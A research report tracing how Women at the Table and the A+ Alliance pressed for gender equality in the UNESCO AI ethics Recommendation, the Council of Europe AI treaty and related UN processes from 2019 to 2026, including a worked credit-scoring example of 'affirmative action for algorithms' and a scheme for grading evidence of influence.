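# Women at the Table and the A+ Alliance in International AI Governance, 2019–2026

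## The organisations, their 2019 demands and their ways into intergovernmental talks

Women at the Table is a civil society organisation in Geneva that works on gender equality in technology, trade and international institutions. In 2019 it started the A+ Alliance for Inclusive Algorithms, a coalition of researchers, technologists and women's rights groups, with Ciudadanía Inteligente, a Latin American foundation with offices in Santiago and Rio de Janeiro. Both organisations have since pressed governments to write gender equality into international rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Over the same period, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, the Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024, and the UN adopted a Global Digital Compact that September.

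The organisations' work starts from a concern about automated decision-making, the use of software, including machine learning, to make or shape decisions about people. According to the Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026), a woman in the United States who looks for a job, a loan or medical care now encounters AI systems at every step, and developers train those systems on records from a world that still disadvantages women.

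Caitlin Kraft-Buchman founded Women at the Table in 2015 and leads it. That year it co-founded International Gender Champions, a network of heads of organisations that includes the UN Secretary-General. Its early campaigns concerned trade and technical standards, before it turned to AI. The A+ Alliance started in August 2019, according to its entry in a project database of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. Women at the Table also presented a declaration titled Affirmative Action for Algorithms at Women in Data Science Zürich that year.

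Women at the Table has stayed in the A+ Alliance throughout, while its partners have changed. By the Alliance's own account, Ciudadanía Inteligente co-led the coalition until 2021, Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica took over from 2021 to 2024 and built up a feminist AI research network, and Code for Africa, a civic technology organisation with staff in 26 African countries, joined as co-lead in 2025. Most of the money on record comes from two government funders, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. IDRC's *Advancing research on feminist artificial intelligence to advance gender equality and inclusion* lists one grant of two million Canadian dollars over 36 months, chiefly for applied research and regional networks, with a smaller strand on getting governments to adopt good practice. The current programme helps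 African women's rights groups build their own AI tools and runs from February 2026 to June 2027, according to A+ Alliance's *Gender & AI Innovation Collective*. Intergovernmental advocacy is therefore one part of the Alliance's work, and probably not the best-funded part.

### Affirmative action for algorithms

The Alliance's founding idea is that designers should build automated systems to correct past inequality, not merely avoid repeating it. Its *What is affirmative action for algorithms?* describes this as a change of purpose "from prediction to correction", and gives subsidies and scholarships as examples of benefits a public body might redistribute this way.

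Credit is a good test case because few women appear in the records lenders learn from. *The Impact of a Women-Specific Credit Scoring Model*, a project page from the research non-profit Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), explains that low-income women in developing countries are less likely to have credit histories, property rights or formal earnings.

In an invented example, a thousand men and a thousand women apply for loans from a bank that wants to lend to anyone with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. 600 of the men and 450 of the women actually meet that bar. But the bank trained its model mostly on data about men, so the model relies on signs of a reliable male borrower, such as a payslip or a property title. A market trader who has always paid her debts but has neither document gets a low score. The model approves 600 men and only 250 women.

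Removing the bias means correcting the prediction. With better data on women, or a separate model for them, the bank finds the 200 creditworthy women it had missed and approves 450 women. A gap of 150 between men and women remains, because women in this example actually have lower or less regular earnings. Active correction closes that gap too. The bank lowers its approval threshold for women, or a government guarantees the riskier loans, until 600 women get credit, the same number as men.

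Legal scholars have terms for this difference, which *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) takes from work by Sandra Wachter and colleagues. A "bias-preserving" measure of fairness requires equal error rates in each group and leaves the underlying inequality unchanged, while a "bias-transforming" measure requires equal approval rates. By these definitions, the repaired model, with its 600 men and 450 women, still preserves bias.

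Researchers have tried the milder repair on real borrowers. In the Dominican Republic, a team working with a savings bank built separate scoring models for men and women, and IPA (2019) reported that 93 percent of women scored higher than they did under a pooled model. That result was preliminary, and higher scores do not guarantee loans or show that the model predicts better. Paul Gertler's *Gender-Differentiated Digital Credit Algorithms Using Machine Learning*, on a later study with the card company RappiCard, describes fairer allocation of credit with no substantive loss of predictive performance. Sean Higgins, one of the Dominican study's researchers, pointed out in an interview, Financial Alliance for Women's *Gender-Differentiated Credit Scoring*, that many countries forbid lenders to use gender in credit decisions. A bank in those countries may therefore break the law by using gender,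 even if it only wants to score women accurately.

A harder objection to active correction is that it treats individuals unequally. If the bank in the example has money for only 1,050 loans, equal numbers mean 525 for each sex, and 75 men who met the threshold get no loan, though none of them did anything to keep women out of the credit records. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) finds the same grievance at the centre of the American dispute over affirmative action, where many people who feel no personal responsibility for past discrimination believe the policy disadvantages them. The law often supports their position. In EU law, as *It's complicated* (2025) explains, direct discrimination occurs when someone treats individuals less favourably because of a protected attribute, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the UK's Equality Act covers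 financial services. On its face, a lower threshold for women looks like direct discrimination.

Defenders answer that the bar was never neutral, because test and credit scores are noisy measures of ability and reliability, and noisier for people whom institutions have shut out. Adjusting the scores can therefore bring the comparison closer to the truth. This argument is persuasive for the 200 women whom the model misjudged, but much weaker for the other 150, whose lower chance of repayment is real. For them, the case has to rest on repairing an injustice. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) offers a legal basis for this in the United States, drawn from court cases on government contracting, which involves measuring the past discrimination and matching the correction to its size. In *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024), Ruohonen worked through a set of scenarios and concluded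 that developers in Europe can lawfully correct discriminatory bias, though some of the scenarios ended in a breach.

In its 2019 texts, Women at the Table wrote of correcting women's visibility and influence "proportionate to the population". This standard is simpler to state than one based on a measured history of discrimination, but harder to defend in court. The texts don't specify when a correction should end or who should bear the burden of it.

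### The twelve recommendations of December 2019

The fullest early version of the demands to reach governments through an official UN channel is a written statement to the Commission on the Status of Women, the UN's main intergovernmental body on gender equality. The UN circulated it on 10 December 2019 as document E/CN.6/2020/NGO/124, with the organisation's name spelled Women@TheTable (2019). The statement was for the session planned for March 2020, which marked 25 years since the Beijing women's conference. Much of it matches, often word for word, the declaration that the A+ Alliance (2025) has since reissued. The declaration has three headings (accountability and transparency, equal numbers of women in design, and international cooperation grounded in human rights) and addresses governments, companies and civil society together, while the statement divides the demands into twelve recommendations.

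| Subject | Recommendation | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Put gender balance in AI decision-making on the official agenda | Everyone who funds, designs, adopts or evaluates the systems |
| Representation | Employ a range of intersectional feminists in design teams | No one named; in practice, employers |
| Representation | Require companies to report gender balance targets in design teams, and reward balanced teams | States, by placing a duty on companies |
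| Representation | Require the same of universities and start-ups, including when they apply for grants | States and grant-makers |
| Research and data | Create research funds on gender and AI that reach beyond computer science | No one named |
| Research and data | Agree measures of digital inclusiveness and publish them yearly, broken down by sex | The UN, the International Monetary Fund, development banks and the OECD |
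| Research and data | Produce open gender-disaggregated datasets and supervise how data are collected | No one named |
| Testing and impact assessment | Adopt algorithmic impact assessments and test systems throughout their life | Public bodies and companies |
| Testing and impact assessment | Pilot affirmative action for algorithms | Public institutions |
| Law | Strengthen legal accountability, with wider powers for sector regulators or new oversight mandates | States |
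| Law | Review how existing human rights law applies to automated decisions and gender | All UN agencies |
| Procurement | Write gender-responsive buying rules with hard targets | All levels of government, and other organisations |

Most of the 2019 demands are addressed to states. Only the call for impact assessments and testing is addressed directly to companies, which otherwise appear as parties for states to regulate. Two demands are addressed to the UN. Women at the Table wanted UN agencies to work out what existing human rights law already requires, and neither demand was for a new treaty.

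The demands vary in strength. The procurement rules include hard targets, and the legal proposals include liability. An algorithmic impact assessment, a structured check of how a system may affect people, appears as a "self assessment framework", so the body that runs the system would assess it. The same recommendation also includes independent auditing and certification, but a government could adopt the self-assessment without them.

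Women at the Table also uses its key term, affirmative action for algorithms, loosely. At one point it means gender equality in automated decision-making generally, to be reached by including women in funding, design and adoption. In the recommendation on pilots, it means allocating scholarships or subsidies to women whom earlier systems left behind. Almost any government could sign up to the broad sense, but the narrow one is the Alliance's distinctive proposal, and an international text that only warns against bias has not adopted it.

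Four of the twelve items concern representation, and the statement supports them with figures from the time, including a World Economic Forum estimate that women made up 22 percent of AI professionals worldwide. The imbalance has persisted. Bowman (2026) reported in *Are women missing out on tech jobs?* that men hold 80 percent of head-of-AI positions and 76 percent of engineering positions, but these job categories differ from the earlier ones, so the two sets of figures cannot show a trend.

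### Routes into the talks

States negotiate and adopt these texts, and civil society organisations have no vote. They can get formal access to the UN through consultative status, an accreditation from the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). ECOSOC's *Decision 2018/252* (2018) gave Women at the Table "special" status on 24 July 2018, along with 209 other organisations. The rules date from a resolution of ECOSOC (1996). An organisation with special status may send observers to public meetings of the Council's commissions, ask to be heard, and submit written statements, which the Secretary-General circulates in full if they are no longer than 1,500 words. Only the smaller group of organisations with general status may propose agenda items. The December 2019 statement was circulated under these rules, which does not imply that any state agreed with it.

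The status can also be revoked. In June 2026 Switzerland's deputy representative delivered the *Joint Statement at the ECOSOC Management Segment* (2026) on behalf of 35 other states, protesting that the committee in charge had recommended withdrawing one organisation's status and suspending another's without giving either clear written reasons. The two organisations had four days to answer questions. Women at the Table is not involved in that dispute, but its access depends on the same committee.

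Outside the Council's structure, each body sets its own terms. Some hold open consultations, publishing a draft and inviting comments from anyone. Others give selected organisations observer seats, which may allow them to speak and circulate proposals while the text is still being negotiated. Groups without a seat can sign joint letters or form coalitions, as Women at the Table and eight other organisations did in 2023 with the Gender in Digital Coalition. A coalition carries more weight than a single signatory, but anyone studying its influence later will find it difficult to tell whose idea a given sentence was.

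Kraft-Buchman has also been unusually active on panels and in expert groups. *Caitlin Kraft-Buchman*, a speaker biography from the French peace forum Normandie pour la Paix, lists her as co-chair of the 2023 expert group for the Commission on the Status of Women and a member of the network of experts around the UN Secretary-General's AI advisory body. She also belongs to a UNESCO working group of women on AI ethics and co-leads a group on digital technology with the head of the ITU. Such posts bring an advocate close to officials before a draft exists, but they leave fewer written records than the other ways into talks. *Renata Avila*, a Stanford PACS fellowship profile of the lawyer who then directed Ciudadanía Inteligente, describes how she and her colleagues built up the Alliance during the pandemic by "roaming the chat box" of online UN meetings instead of the corridors.

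What an organisation can win depends on whether the text under negotiation is binding. A treaty such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention binds the states that ratify it. The UNESCO Recommendation and the Global Digital Compact create political commitments that no court can enforce, so governments can accept generous language in them with little consequence. The A+ Alliance sets the higher standard of binding oversight. Its *What is gender-responsive AI governance?* argues that commercial incentives override good intentions and that, without binding oversight, bias persists because no one is required to measure it.

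### Grading the evidence for influence

Access is easy to document and influence is hard, so it helps to sort the evidence into four grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. Presence: someone from the organisation attended, held a seat or spoke.
2. A submission on record: a dated document in which the organisation asks for something specific.
3. Matching wording: the language requested turns up in the official text after the submission, and earlier drafts lack it.
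4. Attribution: an official or a drafter credits the organisation with the change.

Matching wording between the Alliance's demands and an AI agreement is the evidence of influence most easily misread. Dozens of groups ask for sex-disaggregated data, and UN texts used the phrase long before 2019, so its appearance in an agreement is almost no evidence of the Alliance's influence. A clause on algorithms that allocate scholarships to women would be much stronger evidence, because few other groups were asking for one. Credits from officials can also mislead, because officials thank participants out of courtesy. A credit is most useful when it names the passage that changed.

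An organisation's account of its own success gets no grade in this scheme and serves only as a lead to follow up. The older claims of Women at the Table show why. The ITU entry on the organisation as a prize nominee credits it with conceiving and advocating a 2017 declaration on trade and women's economic empowerment, which more than 120 states and observers joined. The entry also lists among its achievements a 2019 declaration on gender-responsive standards with more than 50 signatory bodies. The organisation may well have contributed a great deal to both declarations, but the entry includes no testimony to that effect from a trade or standards official.

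A+ Alliance's *Our Impact* is mostly about research, prototypes and training, including a collection of feminist AI research that the Alliance calls the largest it knows of. The Alliance makes only two claims about governance. It says it co-led the Generation Equality coalition on technology and innovation, a UN-backed partnership, and so carried its agenda "into multilateral policy". It also says that impact assessments, life-cycle testing, procurement guidelines with hard targets and open gender-disaggregated datasets have moved "from proposal toward standard practice" since 2019. The Alliance does not say that it caused this shift, and it names no government that has adopted procurement targets.

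Kraft-Buchman (2024) was gloomier in *It's time to fix AI*, an opinion article for the development news site Devex. She repeated the 2019 demands almost unchanged, called the political will to act weak, and wrote that global guidelines on accountability "do not yet exist". By then the UNESCO Recommendation was nearly three years old and the Council of Europe had adopted its treaty. The impact page names only one multilateral process, Generation Equality. It omits the Recommendation, the treaty, the Global Partnership on AI and the Global Digital Compact.

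## The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, 2020–2021, and its follow-up

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, started work on an AI text within months of the Alliance's founding. In November 2019 its General Conference, where all member states have a seat, instructed the Director-General to prepare a recommendation on AI ethics within two years. Member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021. It has a chapter on gender, and several provisions resemble what Women at the Table had asked for. Two earlier public drafts show roughly when each provision entered the text, and the dates mostly weaken the case that the Alliance was responsible for them.

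### From expert group to adopted text

The Director-General appointed an Ad Hoc Expert Group in March 2020. Its members met online because of the pandemic and finished in about six weeks. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) is dated 15 May.

A public consultation followed from June to August. An online questionnaire drew more than 800 responses, regional meetings had over 500 participants, and workshops had about 500 more. Together they produced over 50,000 comments. The experts revised the text in August and early September, and UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September, went to governments for written comments. Governments then negotiated the wording at meetings in 2021.

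A provision in the May version therefore predates the public consultation. If a provision first appears in the September version, the experts added it after reading the consultation comments. Only wording new to the adopted text can reflect the governments' written comments and negotiations, although some governments could give their views earlier, because host countries helped run the regional meetings.

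### Gender in the three texts

The May version has no gender chapter. Under paragraph 47, states should help women and girls take part in every stage of an AI system's life, through incentives, mentors and protection from harassment. Paragraph 53 covers job programmes for women and underrepresented groups, to be carried out "if feasible". Paragraphs 73 and 77 concern women in AI education and research. Gender also appears in lists of biases to minimise and groups to include in governance. Nearly all of these provisions aim to bring more women into the field, with very little on how AI systems affect women outside it.

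By September the experts had added a full chapter, Policy Area 6, in paragraphs 89 to 94. Under this chapter, states should set aside public money for gender-related schemes and include a gender action plan in their digital policies. Ethical impact assessments, the text's main tool for checking AI systems, should include a gender perspective throughout. The chapter also lists gender gaps that AI could worsen, including those in pay, unpaid care work and seats on company boards. The passage on job programmes no longer included the words "if feasible".

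The adopted chapter runs from paragraph 87 to 93. It is one paragraph longer than in the September draft because UNESCO moved an existing passage on women in AI research there from the education chapter. The changes within paragraphs matter more. Under the September draft, states were to keep gender stereotypes and discriminatory bias out of AI systems. Paragraph 90 of the adopted text adds that they should "identify and proactively redress these". Paragraph 89 now commits states to using AI to eliminate existing gender gaps, where the September draft only warned against widening them. Outside the chapter, paragraph 76 gained a clause on disaggregating data by gender.

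The text also lost references to sexual orientation and gender identity in the last stage. The September draft listed both among the characteristics that have no bearing on human dignity, but the adopted list omits them and ends with "any other grounds". A reference to violence against "all other types of gender identities" became a reference to underrepresented groups. Governments also made the instrument explicitly voluntary. For an alliance that asks for women "in all their intersections", the final text is weaker than the draft on sexual orientation and gender identity, though its language on bias is stronger.

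### The twelve demands and the adopted text

Women@TheTable (2019) sent a statement with twelve demands to a different UN body, the Commission on the Status of Women. The statement is dated five months before UNESCO's first version of the Recommendation, so it provides a fixed list to compare the Recommendation with. On a fairly generous reading, the Recommendation covers four of the demands, partly covers four and omits four.

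| Demand of December 2019 | Closest provision in the adopted text | Result | When the provision first appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender balance in AI decision-making | Para 91: policies for women in top management, on boards and in research teams | Covered | September 2020 |
| Intersectional feminists in design teams | Para 67: development teams that reflect the population | In part | May 2020; the population clause is new in 2021 |
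| Companies report gender targets; rewards for balanced teams | Para 91: incentives and public funds, but no duty to report | In part | September 2020 |
| The same for universities and start-ups, including in grant applications | Paras 91–92: research money and incentives, but no disclosure | In part | May and September 2020 |
| Research funds on gender and AI, beyond computer science | Paras 107 and 110: AI ethics research across disciplines, but no gender fund | In part | May 2020 |
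| UN-wide review of human rights law, automated decisions and gender | None | Missing | – |
| Yearly figures on digital inclusiveness, broken down by sex | Para 133: indicators for AI policy, with no yearly figures by sex | Missing | – |
| Pilots of affirmative action for algorithms | None | Missing | – |
| Algorithmic impact assessments and testing | Paras 50–53, 57 and 87: impact assessment, testing before release, self-assessment by public bodies, a gender perspective | Covered | May 2020; the gender perspective in September; testing before release in 2021 |
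| Stronger legal accountability | Paras 62 and 68: oversight bodies and liability rules | Covered | May 2020 |
| Gender-responsive procurement with hard targets | None | Missing | – |
| Open gender-disaggregated datasets and supervised collection | Para 76: open datasets, vigilance over collection, disaggregation by gender | Covered | May 2020; the gender clause is new in 2021 |

UNESCO addresses its recommendations to its member states, which explains two of the omissions. The Recommendation was an unlikely place to order a review by all UN agencies or to tell the International Monetary Fund what to publish. The omission on procurement is harder to explain, since governments do buy AI. Paragraph 62 covers states that acquire AI for sensitive uses such as welfare and policing, and provides for oversight of the effects, but it sets no gender conditions for suppliers. The nearest substitute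 is in paragraph 91, under which public funds for innovation, research and technologies should go to companies "with clear gender representation". A government could apply that to its purchases, but it would have no target to meet.

The demands that the Recommendation covers are also the less distinctive ones. Impact assessments and liability rules were already in the May version, which the experts wrote before the consultation opened, and many organisations were asking for both at the time, so the resemblance is poor evidence of influence. The clause in paragraph 67 on teams that reflect the population recalls the 2019 phrase about women's influence "proportionate to the population". It is also poor evidence, because the paragraph applies to diversity of every kind and the idea that a workforce should resemble the public is much older than the Alliance.

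### What "affirmative action" means in paragraph 91

The adopted text uses the phrase "affirmative action" in paragraph 91, but in reference to funding rather than the Alliance's central idea. Under that paragraph, states should direct public funds to inclusive programmes and companies, and should encourage private funds to do the same "through affirmative action principles". The phrase already appeared with the same meaning in paragraph 93 of the September draft.

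For example, a government could carry out paragraph 91 well by giving a tax break to investment funds that put a fifth of their capital into AI firms led by women. One of those firms could still sell banks a credit model that turns away creditworthy women, and paragraph 91 would not apply to that model. The A+ Alliance, by contrast, describes correction as "a design decision", something developers build into the system early and then test.

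Paragraphs 89 and 90 come closer to the Alliance's idea, without naming it. In the earlier bank example, proactively redressing bias under paragraph 90 would mean finding the 200 creditworthy women whom the model had misjudged. It would not obviously cover the other 150 loans needed to match the number of men, because that shortfall reflected a real gap in earnings. Paragraph 89 might cover them, since under it states should ensure that AI eliminates a list of gaps, the first of which is pay.

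Read literally, the adopted text shares the purpose of affirmative action for algorithms but lacks a method. It doesn't mention lower thresholds, subsidies or scholarships allocated by an algorithm, and it includes no call for public bodies to run trials. A government could cite an app that helps women find better-paid work as compliance with paragraph 89. The A+ Alliance's reissued declaration is more specific, calling for public institutions to lead pilots that draw on social science research about where women have lost out.

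### The Alliance's place in the record

The clearest trace of the Alliance at UNESCO during the drafting of the Recommendation is in *Artificial Intelligence and Gender Equality* (2020), a report by UNESCO's Division for Gender Equality. The division had planned a conference for March 2020, with money from the German government and Google. When the pandemic forced it to cancel, it instead asked experts eight questions, which they answered in writing or by video. The report names 17 of them. Four worked for pymetrics, a company that sells AI hiring tools, and three belonged to the network Women Leading in AI. None is listed as coming from Women at the Table, Ciudadanía Inteligente or the Alliance.

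The Alliance appears in an annex of 33 selected initiatives, which also includes OpenAI and a programme called Teens in AI. Its one-sentence entry describes it as calling for the removal of bias from AI and for more women in the field, but doesn't mention affirmative action for algorithms. So by August 2020 UNESCO's gender staff knew that the Alliance existed and broadly what it wanted. This doesn't establish even presence, the weakest of the four grades of evidence, because the Alliance could have been listed without attending or saying anything.

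The consultation was the obvious way for a group with no members among the experts to influence the draft. The note on the front of the September draft gives totals for responses, participants and comments but no names, so it does not show whether the Alliance was among the 800 or so respondents. A submission would show what the Alliance asked UNESCO for. It would show that the Alliance had an effect only if the experts then added something that the Alliance alone had requested.

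The August report also suggests that governments "explore affirmative actions to counter bias" in their own use of AI, which is closer to the Alliance's proposal than anything in paragraph 91. The report's source is a 2018 World Wide Web Foundation policy brief whose first author is listed as R. Avila, very probably Renata Avila, the lawyer who directed Ciudadanía Inteligente in the Alliance's early days. If so, someone who helped build the Alliance did bring the idea to UNESCO's attention, but through a paper that predates the Alliance. The Recommendation did not include the suggestion about government AI systems.

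Some of the 17 experts were wary of using AI to correct gender inequality. Genevieve Macfarlane Smith of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that such systems could be dangerous because people look less hard for bias in a system with a good purpose. The contributors from pymetrics, which makes a tool of roughly this kind, worried that employers would treat the software as a complete answer and neglect training, promotion and workplace culture. These practical objections are separate from the legal ones about treating individuals unequally. The Alliance's call for testing throughout a system's life addresses the concern about overlooked bias better than the concern about employers' neglect. The objections suggest that UNESCO's gender division was not hearing a united demand for corrective algorithms.

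### Other likely sources of the gender chapter

UNESCO had its own reasons to write about gender. Gender equality has been one of its two global priorities since 2008, and in 2019 it published a widely reported study of digital skills and of voice assistants with female names and submissive personalities. UNESCO also quotes a working document for the Recommendation, numbered just before the May version. That document already argued that gender was too large a subject to treat as a subtopic of bias and should be a separate principle.

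The experts did not take up that suggestion in May, and none of the ten principles in the adopted text is about gender. Other parts of the working document did make it into the text. The working document called for more gender diversity in AI research "both in academia and the private sector". Paragraph 77 of the May version makes nearly the same request, but with "industry" in place of "the private sector", and the passage appears again in the September draft and in paragraph 92 of the adopted text. This is better evidence of origin than anything that connects the text to the Alliance, because the working document served the same drafting process and the wording stays close at each step.

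The gender division is the most plausible source for the chapter as a whole. The foreword to its report, dated 26 August 2020, offers the findings to people working on the Recommendation. The experts were revising the text at the time, and the September draft followed 12 days later. The report and the draft both cover support for women's AI businesses, women in senior posts and public budgets for women in technology. But no official statement credits the division with the chapter, and with 50,000 comments, many others could have contributed.

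The division's report also recommended that governments use their buying power to obtain gender equality commitments from companies, and Smith wanted these to be compulsory for firms bidding for public AI contracts. UNESCO therefore had the idea for a procurement clause from its own staff, regardless of what the Alliance submitted. The experts left the clause out in September, and governments did not add it afterwards.

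The timing suggests that the stronger wording on redress came from the last stage, when governments were commenting and negotiating. A possible model is the Toronto Declaration, a 2018 civil society text on equality in machine learning, under which states have a duty to take "proactive measures" against discrimination. UNESCO cited it by name in the preamble of the September draft, but not in the May version. The Alliance's declaration appears in neither preamble. "Proactive" is a common word in human rights documents, so this too is only a possibility. The governments' written comments could show where the phrase came from, and a comment that proposed it and cited the Alliance would considerably strengthen the case for the Alliance's influence.

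### Follow-up since adoption

The gender chapter's effect depends on governments, which apply the Recommendation voluntarily and monitor themselves. The text provides for UNESCO to supply a readiness assessment, which helps a country judge how well its laws and institutions can cope with AI, and a method of ethical impact assessment. The impact assessment matters more for gender because paragraph 87 calls for it to include a gender perspective. This will have little effect on actual systems unless the people who assess them, for example in welfare or hiring, have to examine how they treat women rather than just tick a box.

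The monitoring provisions became weaker during drafting. The September draft included "the publication of a comparative index" of national AI ethics policies, but the adopted text does not. An index would have let campaigners see which governments had a gender action plan. It was the closest any draft came to the yearly published figures Women at the Table had demanded. The draft also named girls and women among those who should take part in evaluating the policies. The adopted text instead refers generally to vulnerable people, then adds a sentence on gender diversity.

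UNESCO has since set up Women4Ethical AI, a platform of women experts that promotes the gender aspects of the Recommendation. Kraft-Buchman belongs to a UNESCO working group that is probably this platform or part of it. Her membership gives Women at the Table a documented presence in the follow-up, which it lacks for the drafting, and lets her press for procurement rules or pilots as governments decide how to apply the Recommendation.

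## The Council of Europe treaty and the Global Partnership on AI, 2022–2026

There is no visible sign that Women at the Table or the A+ Alliance took part in the talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, negotiated the text in a Committee on Artificial Intelligence from 2022 to 2024. Neither organisation is in the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) for the committee's January 2023 meeting or its *List of Participants* (2024) for the March 2024 meeting, the last before adoption. They are also not among the civil society groups that the Council listed for October 2023 and January 2024. The lists include observers that sent nobody, so an organisation with observer status would appear even if it did not attend.

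The main civil society letter of 2023 came from groups that already had seats, but outsiders could endorse it. The letter, *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), lists endorsers from as far away as Nigeria and Brazil, but not Women at the Table or the A+ Alliance. The one link between Women at the Table and the treaty is a session on digital justice in April 2026, almost two years after the treaty's adoption, at which Caitlin Kraft-Buchman spoke. According to International Gender Champions' *Digital Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants discussed the treaty among other frameworks. Her message was mostly about a separate UN process.

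### Access to the drafting

A seat on the committee would have given limited influence. Under the terms of reference in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, observers could attend meetings but not vote. In January 2023, governments excluded civil society from the smaller group that did the drafting. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had contributed to the work for more than two years, protested at the time, and its running record, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), includes that protest. Civil society groups asked at least to watch the drafting sessions, and in July they were still objecting to their exclusion.

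But new observers continued to join. The Council of Europe listed the small Swiss group Pour Demain and the European Trade Union Confederation as candidates in April 2023, and both were full observers by October. A Geneva organisation with UN accreditation could probably have become an observer if it had wanted to.

Others also spoke for gender equality in the committee. Its Gender Equality Rapporteur, Jana Novohradska of a Slovak ministry, gave the keynote at a webinar held alongside the April 2023 meeting. The Council of Europe's *AI and Gender* (2023) also lists Ivana Bartoletti, co-founder of Women Leading in AI, as a speaker. The Council's Gender Equality Commission sent representatives to the January 2023 and March 2024 meetings. Equinet, the European network of public equality bodies, became an observer and issued a joint statement with national human rights institutions. Equinet's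 *Safeguarding equality in Europe* called for independent oversight and enforcement.

Most of what civil society asked for was not specific to gender. The July 2023 letter called for a binding treaty with a broad definition of AI, impact assessments open to the public, criteria for banning unacceptable systems, and effective redress. It opposed any blanket exemption for defence or national security. In September, groups proposed as a fallback that the treaty allow governments to restrict particular rights on national security grounds, but only if the restriction was clearly set out in law, necessary, and proportionate. The treaty would then still cover a fraud detection system run by a security agency, for example, and the agency would have to justify each departure from it.

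### Equality in the draft and the adopted treaty

The draft treaty that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023 shows what was still in dispute before the final round. Contested wording is in square brackets, and some articles have several complete alternatives. The treaty that ministers adopted on 17 May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024) settled these disputes as follows.

| Subject | Draft of December 2023 | Adopted treaty |
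|---|---|---|
| Equality, including gender equality, and non-discrimination | Article 9(1): states take measures so that AI activities respect both | Article 10(1): substantially the same |
| Existing inequalities | Article 9(2): states undertake measures to overcome them | Article 10(2): substantially the same |
| Application of the treaty itself | Article 17: no discrimination on any ground | Article 17: substantially the same |
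| Women in the preamble | Bracketed: discrimination prevents women and others from fully enjoying their rights | Concern about the risk of inequalities, including those women experience |
| Companies | Article 3: three alternatives | Article 3: states address the risks but choose how |
| National security | Article 3: four alternatives, three of them limited to "essential" interests | Article 3: an exemption without the word "essential" |
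| Impact assessment | Article 16: publication of information, where appropriate | Article 16: documentation, with no clause on publication |
| Bans on certain uses | Article 16: states set up mechanisms for them | Article 16: states assess whether they are needed |

The equality articles changed little in the final round and had no brackets in December, which suggests that governments had largely agreed on them by then. The preamble of the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) already mentioned gender equality and the empowerment of women. The committee's rapporteur and the Gender Equality Commission are the most likely sources of this language, but no drafter has credited them with it.

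Civil society lost most of the arguments about scope. The treaty covers companies, but a state may apply the obligations to them directly or take "other measures" of its own choosing. It excludes national defence. A state need not apply the treaty to national security activities, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The EU's data protection supervisor had also raised concerns in March 2024 about the text's scope and its lack of clear prohibitions.

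Article 10(2) is the closest the treaty comes to affirmative action for algorithms. It aims for "fair, just and equitable outcomes", which goes beyond equal treatment. If a public loan fund used the credit model from the earlier bank example, Article 10(1) would give the state a reason to find the 200 misjudged women, and Article 10(2) could support closing the remaining gap of 150 loans. But measures under Article 10(2) must be consistent with a state's existing domestic and international human rights obligations. A government whose law forbids separate thresholds for men and women could keep that law and still comply.

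The treaty also has no article dedicated to women, although Article 18 covers the needs of children and people with disabilities. UNESCO's Recommendation, by contrast, has a chapter on gender. The treaty has nothing on procurement targets, women in design teams or gender-disaggregated data, all of which Women at the Table had demanded in 2019. This is partly by design, as the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

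A state that ratifies must adopt or keep measures that put the treaty's principles into effect. It must manage risks throughout an AI system's life, provide remedies for human rights violations, ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, and set up independent oversight. The committee later developed HUDERIA, a non-binding method for the risk assessments, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. The Council of Europe did not record Women at the Table or the Alliance among the civil society groups at the committee's last meeting, in November 2025.

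Ten signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024, and Montenegro followed soon after. Signing doesn't bind a state to the full treaty, which enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU complete its own process (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025, and the accompanying decision). In April 2026 the committee's successor was still hearing appeals for ratification and "early entry into force" (Council of Europe, 2026), so the treaty's equality articles did not yet bind anyone. They may still have some effect. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that the treaty's principles can guide the development of human rights standards.

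### The 2026 Recommendation on equality and AI

In March 2026, the Council of Europe issued a separate Recommendation on equality and AI. It advises member states on preventing discrimination in the design and use of AI, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe issues new guidance on AI and gender equality*. A companion text covers accountability for technology-facilitated violence against women and girls. Both were due to be formally presented in Strasbourg in June 2026, according to CADE's *Council of Europe adopts recommendations on AI equality and technology-facilitated violence*.

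The recommendation's main addition on gender is that it is entirely about equality, while the treaty has a few clauses on the subject. It is also addressed to all 46 member states without needing ratification. It isn't binding, but the Council of Europe pointed out in *AI Action Summit 2025* (2025) that states use such recommendations widely and that the European Court of Human Rights cites them. A woman challenging an automated refusal of benefits could therefore cite it to support her argument, though not as the legal basis of her claim.

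The Gender Equality Commission shared responsibility for the text with the Council's anti-discrimination committee, and a group of experts wrote the draft. The Council of Europe reported that the experts agreed in February 2025 to use "persons and groups at risk of discrimination" throughout. That wording treats women as one group among several, even though gender equality was in the draft's working title.

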